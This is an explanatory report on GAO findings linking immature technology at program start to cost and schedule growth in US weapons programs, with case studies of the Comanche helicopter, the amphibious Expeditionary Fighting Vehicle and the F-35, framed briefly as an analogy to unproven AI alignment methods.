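# GAO findings on cost and schedule growth in weapons programs started with immature technology

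## Readiness levels, program start and cost growth

US weapons programs that start with unproven technology overrun their budgets and schedules by more than programs that start with proven technology. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has reported this since 1999, and in July 2026 it was still urging the Defense Department to start programs with mature technology. The finding raises the question of whether relying on an artificial intelligence (AI) alignment method before anyone has demonstrated it in realistic conditions leads to comparable extra cost, delay or harm. An alignment method is a training or design technique that developers use to make an AI model behave as they intend. One common example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it produces more of the kind they rated highly.

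GAO is the audit office of the US Congress, so the departments whose spending it examines do not direct its work. It gives weapons a good deal of attention because the sums are large and overruns have consequences. In *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), GAO reported that new weapons had become so expensive that the services could buy significantly fewer than planned. Federal law now requires a yearly review. The 24th, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), covers 104 programs with a combined price above $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are major defense acquisition programs, which will cost more than $1 billion to develop and test or more than $4.5 billion to buy, in 2024 dollars.

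### The nine levels

To compare programs, GAO adopted NASA's scale for grading how proven a technology is. A NASA researcher devised the original seven-level scale in 1974, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The version now in general use has nine technology readiness levels (TRLs).

In 1999 GAO explained the scale with an imaginary communications radio for an aircraft. At level 1 scientists have observed the basic principles the radio would rely on, and at level 2 someone has worked out an application, perhaps only on paper. The radio reaches level 3 when analysis and some tests of separate elements, such as a circuit, support the idea. At level 4 the basic components work together in a rough laboratory version. At level 5 engineers have connected hand-built versions of all the radio's basic elements and tested them as a set. This "breadboard" may work like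 a radio, but it does not look like one, because its parts sit on plywood and are wired together by hand.

At level 6, a model well beyond the breadboard works in a laboratory demonstration. The radio is still generic, and this is the last step before engineers tailor it to a particular aircraft. At level 7, they put the components in a case that resembles the final design and demonstrate the radio aboard a stand-in for the intended aircraft. At level 8, the radio is in its final form in the cockpit of the real aircraft and works with the other equipment there. It reaches level 9 after operating successfully through several test missions.

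A readiness level records what engineers have demonstrated so far. It does not measure how hard the next step will be, which some agencies estimate with separate methods. It also applies only to a particular use. A radio with years of service in transport planes may drop several levels when a program puts it in a missile, because nobody has shown that it works there. The scale suits software less well than hardware. Assessors can judge software inside a device by watching the device perform, but they have nothing physical to observe when a system consists only of software. In 2020 GAO described the practice of grading such systems as still evolving.

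### Level 6 or level 7

GAO considers a technology mature if it has reached level 7, which requires demonstration in an operational environment, by the start of product development. The law sets a lower standard for the Defense Department. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the official who approves the start of a major program must confirm that the decision took into account whether the program's technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment", which is the wording of level 6. This is a weaker requirement than the certification the law demanded until December 2024.

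GAO defines a relevant environment as one that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real use. An operational environment has to address all the requirements of the final system, including those that come from the vehicle carrying it. A team testing the radio at level 6 must therefore decide which stresses matter. If it faithfully reproduces vibration and heat in the laboratory but overlooks electrical noise from the aircraft's radar, the radio can pass even though that noise would defeat it in use. At level 7 the radio flies, so it is exposed to the noise even if nobody anticipated it, unless the stand-in aircraft has a different radar, which is one reason for having a level 8. GAO's guidance partly addresses the problem by saying that a program claiming level 6 for a piece of hardware should explain how its test environment differed from the operational one and what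 problems remain.

A program can therefore meet the legal standard even though GAO classes its technology as immature. This would happen if its radio had passed every laboratory test but had never left the ground. GAO's "immature" category is wide enough to include both a paper concept at level 2 and a working prototype that lacks only a flight test.

GAO has also not always put the threshold at quite the same level. In its 2020 guide, technologies move into a formal program at level 6 or higher, "preferably" level 7. In its 1999 results, the visible break was between levels 5 and 6, though at an earlier decision point. Defense officials who used the scale told GAO at the time that a lower level could be acceptable if the schedule and budget left room to finish the technology, while a higher one might be necessary if the whole product depended on it.

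GAO makes a standing exception for satellites, accepting technology as mature at level 6, when a prototype has passed its tests on the ground. The operational environment for a satellite part is space, and a program can hardly test a prototype there without launching it. GAO described level 6 as the highest level that space technology can reach short of operating in space. The exception allows for the difficulty of testing, but a ground-tested satellite part has no more evidence behind it than a ground-tested radio.

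### Program start and critical technologies

GAO focuses on a technology's readiness level at program start, the decision to commit to developing a specific weapon. The timing matters because nearly every technology that survives eventually reaches level 9. Program start is now usually Milestone B, when a program enters engineering and manufacturing development. GAO describes this milestone as the official start of a program, when the government makes major commitments of resources.

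In the 1990s the department launched programs one phase earlier, often in the middle of technology development. Commercial firms waited until their technology was ready and treated launch and the start of product development as the same event. The level that people regarded as acceptable depended on which of these points they had in mind:

| Whose standard | Decision point | Lowest acceptable level |
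|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, 1999 | Program launch (the earlier phase) | 6 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, 1999 | Engineering and manufacturing development | 7 |
| Most leading commercial firms, 1999 | Start of product development | 8 |
| Federal law, current | Milestone B | 6 |
| GAO, current | Start of product development | 7 (6 for satellites) |

The argument for waiting until a technology is mature is that delays cost more once a program has committed to product development. Before then, a small team of technologists works on the problem in a laboratory, where failed tests are normal. Afterwards, a large engineering force has been assembled to design and build the product, and it must be paid every month that it waits for a part. Industry experts told GAO that solving a problem before product development saves ten times as much as solving it afterwards, though this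 figure is a rule of thumb that GAO did not measure.

Assessors grade only critical technologies, which are those that are new or used in a new way and that the system needs to meet its requirements. A novel infrared sensor that the pilot needs to fly at night would qualify, but ordinary landing gear on a new aircraft would not. Drawing up the list takes judgment, and it affects the verdict because technologies left off the list are not graded. GAO warns that programs can wrongly leave out technologies they have long experience with. Practitioners also worry that good grades for a few separate technologies may be a poor guide to the readiness of a system in which many parts have to work together.

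### The three knowledge points

Since 1998, GAO has described good development as a sequence of three "knowledge points", the first of which is settling the technology. It drew these from the practice of successful companies. GAO's *Capturing Design and Manufacturing Knowledge Early Improves Acquisition Outcomes* (2002) gives the fullest account.

The first knowledge point, which concerns technology, should come before program start. A program reaches it when the developer has what it needs to deliver what the customer wants: enough time and money, a preliminary design, and technologies that already work in their intended environment. Readiness levels measure whether the technologies meet that standard.

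At the next stage, design, the developer should be able to show that the product will meet its requirements. GAO's standard is that at least 90 percent of the engineering drawings are complete before work begins on the first articles. The F-22 fighter had about a quarter of its drawings at its design review and needed almost three more years to reach 90 percent.

The third point, production, comes when the manufacturer can repeatedly make a reliable product at the planned cost and quality. Evidence includes statistical data showing that critical manufacturing processes stay within tolerance. The PAC-3 missile, an interceptor for the Patriot air-defense system, went into production with less than 40 percent of its processes under such control. Workers had to build, test and rework its seekers, which find the target, four times on average before they were acceptable.

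Each point builds on the one before. If a sensor turns out heavier than expected, the drawings have to change, which disrupts production, so a gap at the first point tends to reappear later, when it costs more to fix. This mechanism is plausible and fits the weapons cases. The commercial evidence is thinner, because GAO obtained no specific cost or schedule data from the five companies it visited for the 2002 report, and most of the examples the companies gave were anecdotal.

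### Measuring growth and slip

GAO measures overruns against a program's first full estimate, generally the one set at Milestone B, and keeps using that estimate even after the Defense Department restructures the program and gives it a new one. It converts all costs to the dollars of a single year so that inflation does not count as growth.

Take an invented program for a patrol drone. At Milestone B, in January 2020, the program office estimates that 100 drones will cost $2,000 million in 2025 dollars, and that the first unit will be able to operate them in January 2028. Six years later the office puts the cost at $2,860 million in the prices it now expects to pay. If those prices are 10 percent above 2025 levels, the comparable figure is $2,860 million ÷ 1.10, or $2,600 million. Cost growth is the increase divided by the first estimate:

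(2,600 − 2,000) ÷ 2,000 = 30 percent.

The office now expects first operational use in January 2030. The schedule has slipped 24 months, or 25 percent of the 96 months originally planned.

Both numbers can be misleading. If the Air Force then cuts its order to 70 drones and the total falls back to $2,000 million, cost growth drops to zero, even though each drone now costs about $28.6 million instead of the planned $20 million, so GAO also reports unit costs. Slip is counted only when a program officially sets a new date. In 2026 GAO found eight programs that had postponed tests or production decisions without officially moving the date of first use by a similar amount, and it expected more delays.

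The most serious difficulty is with the first estimate. Suppose a careful estimator in January 2020 would have put the drone's cost at $2,500 million, but the program office wrote down $2,000 million because the program might not have been funded at a higher figure. The same final cost of $2,600 million is then 4 percent growth over the careful estimate and 30 percent over the official one.

Cost growth equals the later cost divided by the first estimate, minus one, so it rises if the later cost goes up or if the first estimate was too low. Only a higher later cost can be a penalty for starting early, but low estimates and immature technology probably occur together. In 1999 GAO described new programs as under pressure to offer unique performance at low cost, which encourages their sponsors to accept unproven technology and gives them a reason to be optimistic about cost. In its 2020 guide,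 GAO attributes cost growth and delay in many programs to overly optimistic assumptions about how a technology would mature. Such a program would show large cost growth even if waiting for the technology would have saved nothing, because its first estimate was much lower than a careful one would have been.

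## GAO's 1999 study of 23 technologies

GAO first gathered evidence for its finding by comparing 23 technologies between March 1998 and June 1999. Nineteen came from five weapons programs: the Army's Comanche helicopter and Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition (BAT), a small weapon for destroying tanks; the Navy's Virginia-class attack submarine; the Marine Corps' Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle (AAAV), which was to carry troops from ship to shore; and the Air Force's Airborne Laser. The other four were commercial. Ford was working on voice-activated controls, adaptive cruise control and night vision for cars, and Hughes Space and Communications had a new kind of solar cell for satellites.

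GAO picked companies with a reputation for developing advanced products quickly, and a mix of weapons programs with and without problems, rather than a random sample. It asked the managers of each technology to rate, on the nine-level scale, how mature it had been when it entered the product. For the commercial technologies, that was the start of product development. For the weapons, it was program launch, which in the 1990s came a phase earlier. The ratings ranged from 2, for an acoustic sensor in BAT, to 9, for the submarine's periscope.

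### Levels and outcomes

Only four of the products had been in development long enough to have results:

| Product | Readiness levels on entry | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5 (engine, rotor); 3 (infrared sensor, helmet display, avionics) | 101 percent | 120 percent |
| BAT submunition | 3 (infrared seeker, warhead, navigation unit, data processors); 2 (acoustic sensor) | 88 percent | 62 percent |
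| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 (solar cells) | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 (cruise control, voice controls) | None | None |

GAO concluded that programs whose key technologies had reached levels 6 to 8 at launch were meeting their cost, schedule and performance goals, while programs that launched with key technologies at level 5 or lower had large overruns. The table leaves out ten technologies. Nine belonged to weapons programs that had not been in product development long enough to report results. Of these programs, the AAAV and the submarine had so far stayed within 15 percent of their estimates, and GAO treated them as examples to follow. The Airborne Laser had started with its two main technologies at levels 3 and 4 and still had technical problems with them. The tenth technology was Ford's night vision, which had reached level 8 but never went into a car because it missed its cost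 target and the Jaguar team turned it down.

Comparing four technologies within the Comanche program is more informative than the table as a whole, because all four had the same program office and went through the same budget cuts. The engine and rotor entered the program at level 5. The infrared sensor, for flying at night and in bad weather, entered at level 3, as did the avionics, a single modular system that was to replace separate radios and navigation equipment. The engine and rotor had fewer problems and added little to the overruns, whereas neither the sensor nor the avionics had passed level 5 about ten years after launch. Problems that affected the whole program cannot explain this difference, but engines and rotors may be easier to develop than avionics, whatever level they start from.

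### The acoustic sensor and the periscope

The Army wanted BAT to attack armored vehicles up to 500 kilometers away. The weapon had to find its targets by the noise they made, so it depended on an acoustic sensor that existed only in paper studies when the program began in 1985. A contractor had proposed the weapon and its technologies. Army leaders accepted the idea, drafted requirements and assigned the program to a manager, with little or no review by the Army's technologists.

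The engineers then had to reduce interfering noise, develop microphones with enough range and shrink the sensor to fit the system that would deliver it. They had no prototype until more than six years after the program's launch, when it had already entered engineering and manufacturing development. The manager could not substitute an older sensor because the Army had nothing else that could do the job, so when technical problems appeared, the only choice was to take longer and spend more.

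The contractor's original BAT design used a navigation unit already in production for other systems, but after the program began, the contractor replaced it with a newer quartz-based unit. The program manager asked an Army research center for an assessment, and the center recommended proven technology instead. The program eventually went back to an existing unit.

By contrast, the Navy tested the Virginia-class submarine's periscope at sea before making it a requirement. A conventional periscope is a set of telescoping shafts that passes through every deck when lowered, so it largely determines where the control room can go. In 1988 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency began developing a mast of sensors that sends its pictures down by cable and needs no such shaft. Engineers tested it on land in 1991, and the Navy took it to sea aboard the USS Memphis in 1992 and 1993. The Navy made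 it a requirement for the Virginia class in 1995.

By then the periscope was at level 9, and designers could plan the submarine's layout around it. Doing so with an unproven periscope would have been dangerous, since a failure would have forced the Navy to redesign the submarine drastically. In *Defense Acquisition*, his Senate testimony as head of GAO, Walker (2000) reported that the periscope had so far caused no cost or schedule problems.

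The Navy also showed some flexibility with the same submarine's weapon ejection system, which launches torpedoes. It preferred a quieter and lighter rubber-based design, but this failed its endurance tests. The Navy then used the proven system from the older Seawolf submarine, accepting slightly higher cost and weight, and planned to introduce the new design on the fourth boat. BAT's manager had no such option with the acoustic sensor, so the two programs differed in the alternatives available as well as in the maturity of their technology.

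### How immature technology raises cost

According to GAO, the overruns occurred partly because delays cost more once a program has its large engineering workforce. A failed test at that stage also threatens a promised date and a fixed budget. One official told GAO that programs with unfinished technology had to "pull double duty" by inventing a technology while integrating it into a product. The official thought the two tasks were about equally difficult.

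Budget rules made it hard to stop and fix the problem. The department required a program to have funding for the current year and in its plans for the next six. If a manager in the early phase discovered that a technology needed another year of work, taking that year would delay the start of engineering and manufacturing development. The program might then lose its funding for that phase, and then its support altogether. Managers therefore had good reason to move on with the technology unfinished, which left the remaining work for the period when staff should have been designing the product and preparing to manufacture it.

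Finishing the technology in a laboratory would avoid this, but the laboratories had too little money. They received about $8 billion a year, or 20 percent of the department's research and development budget, and spread it over several thousand projects. They normally stopped at level 5, after showing that an idea was feasible. Taking a technology further could cost $100 million or more. Weapons programs had about $30 billion for far fewer projects, and the F-22 fighter alone sometimes received more than $2 billion in a year. Developers often had to move a technology into a weapons program early to get the money to mature it.

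The Air Force began the Airborne Laser in 1992 as an eight-year laboratory project to bring the laser and its beam control to technology readiness level 6 or 7 before any weapons program started. The plan resembled GAO's successful cases, but it would cost $800 million and in some years would need almost $200 million from the Air Force's science budget.

In 1996 the Air Force turned the laboratory project into a weapons program, with the technologies at readiness levels 3 and 4. The project's retired manager told GAO that this was necessary to make the work look real to its future users rather than like a scientific curiosity. The new program received the money, but it had to address all the users' requirements, and it paid for more expensive demonstrations that did not necessarily do more to prove the basic technology.

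Fixed requirements had a similar effect on the Comanche. Its manager doubted that the sensor and avionics would be ready in time and asked to relax the Army's requirements for them. Requirements officials considered the manager too cautious and refused. The Army also rejected a more mature infrared sensor because it was heavier. Ford's managers could reject night vision at readiness level 8, whereas the Comanche's manager had to accept technologies at level 3. GAO attributed the difference to customers, because car buyers can refuse a late or expensive product but the military generally does not.

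In his 2000 testimony, Walker added that competition for funds leads programs to understate their costs, since their estimates have to fit the money available. He described cases where managers could be better off not knowing whether a technology worked than knowing it had problems. His account of the incentives is convincing, but it means some of the measured cost growth may come from low first estimates.

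GAO recommended that the department grade technologies with readiness levels and require level 7 before committing to a weapon's cost and schedule. It also wanted laboratories to bring technologies to at least level 6, and program managers to have the power to refuse immature ones. The department broadly agreed, but said managers already had that power. GAO disagreed, citing the cases it had studied. The department later adopted readiness levels, and GAO eventually listed all six of its recommendations as implemented.

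### The tenfold saving

GAO did not name the industry experts who gave the tenfold figure for early fixes, or show how they arrived at it. GAO probably could not have calculated the ratio from the companies it visited, because they considered their spending on technology development proprietary.

The claim began as an experts' estimate, but GAO later presented it as a minimum. In April 2000 Walker told the Senate that leading firms recognized that solving a technology problem during product development could raise its cost "at least" tenfold, and that waiting until production could raise it a hundredfold. In October 2001, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* said that organizations with good practices recognized the "at least" tenfold increase.

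Late fixes probably cost more, for the reasons GAO gave, but a single multiplier is unlikely to hold for all of them. Replacing BAT's navigation unit with an existing model was a much smaller job than redesigning a submarine around a different periscope would have been. The multiplier also applies to the cost of fixing one problem, not to the cost of a whole program. The Comanche's cost grew by 101 percent, or roughly doubled.

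### Weaknesses of the comparison

The study has only four outcomes, so it cannot separate the effect of technological maturity from the difference between companies and the military. Both successes were commercial products and both failures were weapons. Ford could drop an expensive feature and Hughes could wait for a better market, while the Army insisted on its requirements. These differences might have produced the same results even if readiness levels had no effect. Weapons programs with mature technology would have been a better test, but the two in GAO's study were still at an early stage.

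Comparing BAT and Ford at different decision points also exaggerates the contrast. BAT's acoustic sensor was at level 2 at launch in 1985 but had reached level 5 by 1991, when engineering and manufacturing development began. That later date is closer to when Ford's technologies were graded. At comparable stages, the gap was therefore between levels 5 and 8, which is still large.

An earlier start also leaves more time for problems to arise. According to the Defense Department, 11-year development programs historically had 30 percent cost growth, so some of the growth in BAT and the Comanche may be normal for long programs. Time a company spends waiting before it launches a program does not count as delay. Hughes demonstrated its solar cells on the ground by 1985 and did not commit to the HS-702 until the 1990s, yet the program shows no schedule slip. GAO acknowledged that its recommended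 practices might not make technology mature faster.

The grades relied partly on memory. In 1998 or 1999, managers of BAT and the Comanche graded technologies as they had been a decade or more earlier, already knowing how they had turned out. When the Comanche started, the Army rated its infrared sensor, avionics and helmet display as moderate risks. Looking back, program officials put them at readiness level 3, which implies high risk. GAO took this as a sign that readiness levels would have revealed a danger the Army's method missed. Hindsight could also explain the difference, and managers of a troubled program have a motive to describe the technology they inherited as crude. Some grades rest on events with known dates, such as the periscope's sea trials, so hindsight is unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

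In a note to its results, GAO warned that immature technology was only one of many reasons for the Comanche's overruns. Others included changes that the Army had made to the program's scope, funding and pace so that it could afford it. GAO had reported in 1992 that the Army restructured the program primarily because of affordability. Part of the 120 percent slip is therefore time that the Army chose to add. BAT is the only product in the table for which GAO called technology a main contributor without such a warning.

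### The end of the Comanche

GAO's *Defense Acquisition*, a separate 1999 review of the helicopter, criticized the Army for entering the next phase with high uncertainty and for planning to start production before operational testing. GAO (2001) later found that the estimated cost of development and production had risen by almost $4.8 billion.

Warwick, writing in the magazine *Flight International* about a later GAO assessment, reported that most of the critical technologies were ready after "many years of difficult development." By then, the time needed to reach initial capability had grown from 9 years to 21.

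The Army cancelled the Comanche in February 2004 after spending nearly $7 billion on it, according to VOA's *US Army Cancels $39B Program for Stealth Comanche Helicopter* (2004). It proposed to use the money for 800 other aircraft, including drones. Officials quoted in The Vindicator's *Army cancels program for Comanche copter* said the Army would have spent $14 billion through 2011 on a helicopter not significantly more capable than the upgraded Apaches it already planned to buy. They did not blame immature technology, but the long delay may still have contributed to the cancellation by giving the Army time to improve the Apache.

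### The amphibious vehicle

The AAAV is a harder case for GAO's argument because the Marine Corps largely followed the practice GAO recommends. The Corps wanted a vehicle that could cross open sea at 20 to 25 knots and then fight on land, which required a compact 2,700-horsepower engine. The Office of Naval Research judged the propulsion technology immature, so Navy and Marine leaders postponed the program's launch from 1991 to 1995. By 1995 a near-prototype engine had produced the required power, which put it at level 6. In early 1999 a prototype also met the size and weight limits, which GAO graded as level 7.

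Four of the five critical technologies were mature at the 1995 launch, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). The fifth, a moving-map navigation system, matured later. The program won two Defense Department awards for its management. In December 2000 it entered system development and demonstration, the phase in which engineers were to integrate and test the complete vehicle. The department renamed it the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV) in 2003.

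By 2006 the program's cost had risen 32 percent after inflation, and its first operational use had slipped by four years. The Marines had also lowered their reliability requirement from 70 hours of operation between serious failures to 43.5. In tests that year, the vehicles averaged 4.5 hours between failures, though the program had expected 17.

According to *The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle* (2008), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, the vehicles completed two of eleven attempted amphibious missions, one of ten gunnery missions and none of three land missions. Crews had to remove about 1,900 pounds of armor to reach high speed on water. In June 2007 the Marine Corps decided to repeat the entire development phase.

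GAO's *Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV) Program Faces Cost, Schedule, and Performance Risks* (2010) reported that the program's estimated development cost had risen 133 percent since December 2000, after inflation. The estimated cost per vehicle had risen from $8.8 million to $24.3 million, partly because the Marines had cut their planned purchase from 1,013 to 574. Development cost had grown more than the 101 percent reported for the Comanche, which the 1999 study used as a warning. The comparison is rough because the EFV's baseline was set five years after the program began, but the AAAV, as the vehicle was called in 1999, clearly no longer belonged among the successes.

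GAO's 2006 explanation was that the program rushed the design stage. It held its critical design review, which approves construction of full prototypes, in January 2001, a month after the phase began. Tests of earlier prototypes continued for three more years, so engineers were building new vehicles before they had learned all they could from the old ones.

For example, the bow flap, a folding panel at the front that helps lift the vehicle as it moves through water, failed on the early prototypes because of excessive loads. Engineers redesigned it but did not test the new version on those prototypes before installing it on the next set. In 2004 one of the new flaps bent and another cracked. That year a fault in the main computer unit also froze the steering on water, and vibration kept loosening the hydraulic connections until they leaked.

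The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform put more of the blame on management. No single engineer had authority over the whole vehicle. Defense Department auditors had warned about this in 2002 and found little change in 2006. The Marine Corps nevertheless paid the contractor, General Dynamics, more than $60 million in award fees by the end of 2007. Company and Marine officials responded that Congress had underfunded the phase, so they had chosen to build prototypes and fix faults as they emerged.

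Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in January 2011 that he would recommend cancelling the vehicle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marines’ Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV)*, his reasons were that the program had already cost more than $3 billion and would need another $12 billion, and that he thought the Marines could handle the most plausible landings with less specialized equipment. General Dynamics maintained that the redesigned vehicle was doing well in its latest tests and offered to build 200.

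Whether technology was to blame depends on what counts as the technology. Neither the 2006 GAO review nor the House staff report lists the engine, for which the Marines had waited four years, among the main failures. Many of the parts that failed were fairly ordinary, such as hydraulic fittings and a gun turret. GAO therefore treated the program as having settled its technology and then mishandled its design, and concluded that reaching one knowledge point does not guarantee reaching the next.

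Gates, however, said that the vehicle's "aggressive requirements list" had led to significant technology problems. The vehicle weighed 80,000 pounds, carried armor and had to skim across the sea. By 2010, GAO reported, the program's managers and outside experts considered it closer in complexity to a helicopter than to the older ground vehicles on which they had based their reliability forecast. The bow flap, which helped make the vehicle fast on water, also fits Gates's explanation, because engineers were still refining it ten years after the high-speed hull had entered the program at level 6. The technologies may have been mature individually but not in combination, which nobody had graded.

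If GAO was right that the technology was ready, the program started with mature technology and its development cost still rose more than the Comanche's. If Gates was right, the grades overstated the technology's readiness, and GAO accepted them in both 1999 and 2006. In either case, the four-year wait does not appear to have been a mistake, because it gave the program an engine that worked.

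## The Joint Strike Fighter, started in 2001

Some of the grades in GAO's 1999 study came from managers who already knew how their programs had turned out. For the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, GAO collected the grades and published its warning before the program started in October 2001. The fighter has since become the most expensive program in the Defense Department's history, according to GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026.

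The department wanted three versions of one aircraft: a conventional fighter for the Air Force, one for the Navy's aircraft carriers, and one for the Marine Corps and Britain that could take off from short runways and land vertically. No earlier aircraft had combined stealth and supersonic speed with vertical landing, according to RAND's *Root Cause Analyses of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches, Volume 1* (2011).

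In May 2000 GAO reported that the department planned to spend about $200 billion on just over 3,000 aircraft, including Britain's, and to receive the first in 2008. The department expected the Air Force version to cost about $28 million each in 1994 dollars, and the other two versions between $30 million and $38 million. The Congressional Budget Office thought the aircraft could cost as much as 47 to 51 percent more, partly because it estimated the cost of stealth differently. The program's main aim was low cost, which the department planned to achieve partly by proving the critical technologies before engineering and manufacturing development began.

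### Eight technologies below level 7

The program office named eight critical technologies, which GAO described in 2001:

| Critical technology | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Prognostics and health management | Detect faults and predict when the aircraft will need maintenance |
| Integrated support system | Simplify supplies and the upkeep of stealth features |
| Integrated flight and propulsion control | Coordinate the engine with the flight controls, especially in vertical landing |
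| Subsystems | Make electrical power, hydraulics, landing gear and similar equipment lighter and more reliable |
| Integrated core processor | Run the radar, communications and other electronics on commercial processors |
| Radar | Combine functions such as communication, navigation and electronic warfare in lighter, cheaper equipment |
| Manufacturing | Reduce labor and tooling through automated production |
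| Mission systems integration | Merge data from different sensors for the pilot |

All eight technologies were at readiness level 2 or 3 in November 1996, when the competing contractors, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, began work on demonstration aircraft. The program office projected that all eight would still be below level 7 when product development began, and six would be below level 6. GAO did not disclose each technology's level because that might have revealed commercial secrets.

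The contractors mostly lacked evidence that the technologies would work at the required size and weight and in realistic conditions. They had flown some electronics in converted airliners, but the hardware was not always the size and weight the fighter needed. They had built other components to the right size but tested them only on the ground. Vertical landing was more mature because both companies had flown aircraft that could land vertically.

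One of the eight technologies would be only at level 5. If it failed, the planned backup would add several billion dollars to the cost of building and operating the fleet and make the aircraft significantly heavier.

In May 2000 GAO recommended postponing product development until the technologies were ready, without taking away the program's funding as a penalty. The department could keep both contractors in competition for longer, or choose one and pay it to finish the technologies first. Congress responded by requiring a certification from the Secretary of Defense before the contract could go ahead, which GAO counted as implementing its recommendation. Congress also required at least 20 hours of test flights by the vertical-landing aircraft.

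The planned contract date moved from April to October 2001, but the projected maturity grades stayed the same. By October the contractors would have done essentially the work they had planned to finish by April, presumably because nobody had added the demonstrations that would have raised the grades.

GAO repeated its advice on October 19, 2001. If the Defense Department insisted on starting, GAO wanted it to prove the technologies by the critical design review or leave them out of the design. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the department selected Lockheed Martin a week later.

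### The dispute over level 6

The Defense Department rejected GAO's interpretation of the grades. In its reply to the May 2000 report, it regraded the technologies without counting the risk of integrating them and projected that half would reach level 7 and half level 6, which it considered enough. GAO answered that the Air Force's laboratory and leading companies set a higher standard.

GAO and the department also disagreed about what integration meant. GAO accepted that engineers could fit a finished radar into the fighter during product development, but held that they should combine the antenna, transmitter, receiver and processor into a radar of the right size before then. The department acknowledged that integrating the critical technologies would pose the program's highest risks, but it intended to deal with them after the program started.

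The department's other defense was that only mature technologies would go into the first aircraft. GAO replied that many of the immature ones were meant to make the fighter affordable, so leaving them out could raise its cost.

By October 2001 the department had done its own readiness assessment and concluded that both contractors' technologies were mature enough. In its reply to GAO, it conceded that some parts of the eight areas were "other than low risk", but said that these parts concerned integration and were already funded in the next phase. The program managed these risks with the Willoughby templates, a risk-management tool, instead of readiness levels. GAO objected that such methods let officials accept an unsolved problem because there is a plan to solve it.

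GAO had the stronger evidence, because the grades it used came from the program office and agreed with the contractors' own. The law's current wording is closer to the department's position on the separate question of whether level 6 was good enough. All eight technologies would meet that standard on the department's grades, but six would fail on the grades GAO used.

### Weight, first estimates and the 2010 breach

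At Milestone B in October 2001, the department estimated that development would cost $32.3 billion and each of 2,866 aircraft $61.8 million, in 2002 dollars. The unit figure includes a share of the development cost. In *WSARA 2009*, a study the department commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Arnold, Byun and colleagues (2010) traced what happened next.

In 2002 the Navy cut its planned purchase, including the Marines' aircraft, from 1,089 to 680. Meanwhile the design was becoming so heavy that the fighter might miss its main performance requirements. One team proposed weight savings that proved optimistic. Another then redesigned the wing, the bulkheads and the center of the fuselage. This slowed the weight growth but also disrupted the production plans and affected how many parts the three versions could share.

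By the end of 2009 the estimated unit cost was $97.1 million, up 57 percent after inflation. Estimated development cost had risen 40 percent, to $45.1 billion. The Nunn-McCurdy law requires the department to report large increases in unit cost to Congress, and it defines growth of at least 50 percent over the original baseline as a "critical" breach. The department ordered a restructuring in February 2010 and adopted a higher estimate from a joint review team. The Air Force notified Congress of the breach in March.

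Arnold and colleagues attributed 23 percentage points of the growth to errors in the Milestone B estimate, 26 to the redesign and 5 to buying fewer aircraft more slowly. They counted only the estimating errors as a root cause. They regarded the redesign and the smaller purchases as immediate causes whose origins they had not established.

The estimators had used the wrong labor rates, modeled the contractors' fees incorrectly and assumed too light an airframe. The first two mistakes have little to do with technology, since an hour of labor costs the same whether the radar is at level 5 or level 7. RAND also listed underestimated baseline costs among the root causes. The Pentagon's independent cost analysts had come within 5 percent of the program office's estimate in 2001, so the office had not simply ignored a higher figure from inside the department.

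The weight problem is harder to classify. Wings and bulkheads were not on the list of critical technologies, so the program might have raised all eight technologies to level 7 and still discovered the problem only when engineers designed the complete aircraft. But GAO had complained in 2001 that much of the test hardware was the wrong size and weight, and heavier equipment needs a heavier structure. Arnold and colleagues mentioned the demonstration phase's failure to deliver mature technology as a possible underlying cause, but they did not have time to measure its effect.

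### Production before the end of testing

The program also planned to build hundreds of aircraft before it finished testing the design. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) warned that production would begin in 2007 with less than 1 percent of the flight tests complete. A fully equipped aircraft would not fly until 2011, when the department would already have ordered 190 aircraft for about $26 billion. By the planned end of testing in 2013, it would have bought 424 for about $49 billion.

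If a test then showed that a large structural part needed changing, the contractor would have to change the production line and repair the aircraft it had already delivered. Some industry officials told GAO that such changes could cost 10 to 1,000 times as much, depending on how far production had advanced. That range is too wide to be of much use as an estimate.

GAO also reported that development cost had already risen 84 percent from an earlier estimate, made when the plan was for almost 3,000 aircraft. But measured from the October 2001 baseline, the increase by 2004 was 30 percent after adjusting for inflation.

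GAO recommended holding back production until flight tests had shown that the aircraft worked. The department replied that its approach already met GAO's aims. But Congress reduced the number of aircraft it funded for 2007, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, a review from the following year.

Overlap between testing and production is a rival explanation for the overruns because it can raise costs even when a program starts with mature technology. Testing also exposes ordinary design faults, such as a bracket that cracks. Overlap probably explains little of the growth up to 2009, since production was still at an early stage and Arnold and colleagues did not count it among the causes they measured. It matters more for later costs. Immature technology can also increase the overlap if it delays testing while production stays on schedule.

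### The position in 2025 and 2026

The program finished the last phase of its original development in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). By then the estimated cost of acquiring the fleet had grown from $233 billion to $485 billion, although the planned number of US aircraft had fallen to 2,470. These totals include inflation and the cost of upgrades, so the increase cannot be compared with the 57 percent growth in unit cost.

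The main upgrade is Block 4, a package of new weapons, sensors and other capabilities. Many of these depend on Technology Refresh 3, a new set of computer hardware and software. GAO and the department have given different causes for different overruns:

| Overrun | Cause named | Who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost up 57 percent by 2009, after inflation | Estimating errors, redesign, fewer aircraft bought more slowly | Arnold and colleagues, for the department |
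| Acquisition cost up from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012 | Too little knowledge at key decisions; overlap of development and production | GAO |
| Acquisition cost up $43 billion between the 2022 and 2023 estimates | More work added to Block 4; higher Technology Refresh 3 costs | Program officials |
| Block 4 cost up from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021 | Added work, delays, test facilities and a weak business case | GAO |
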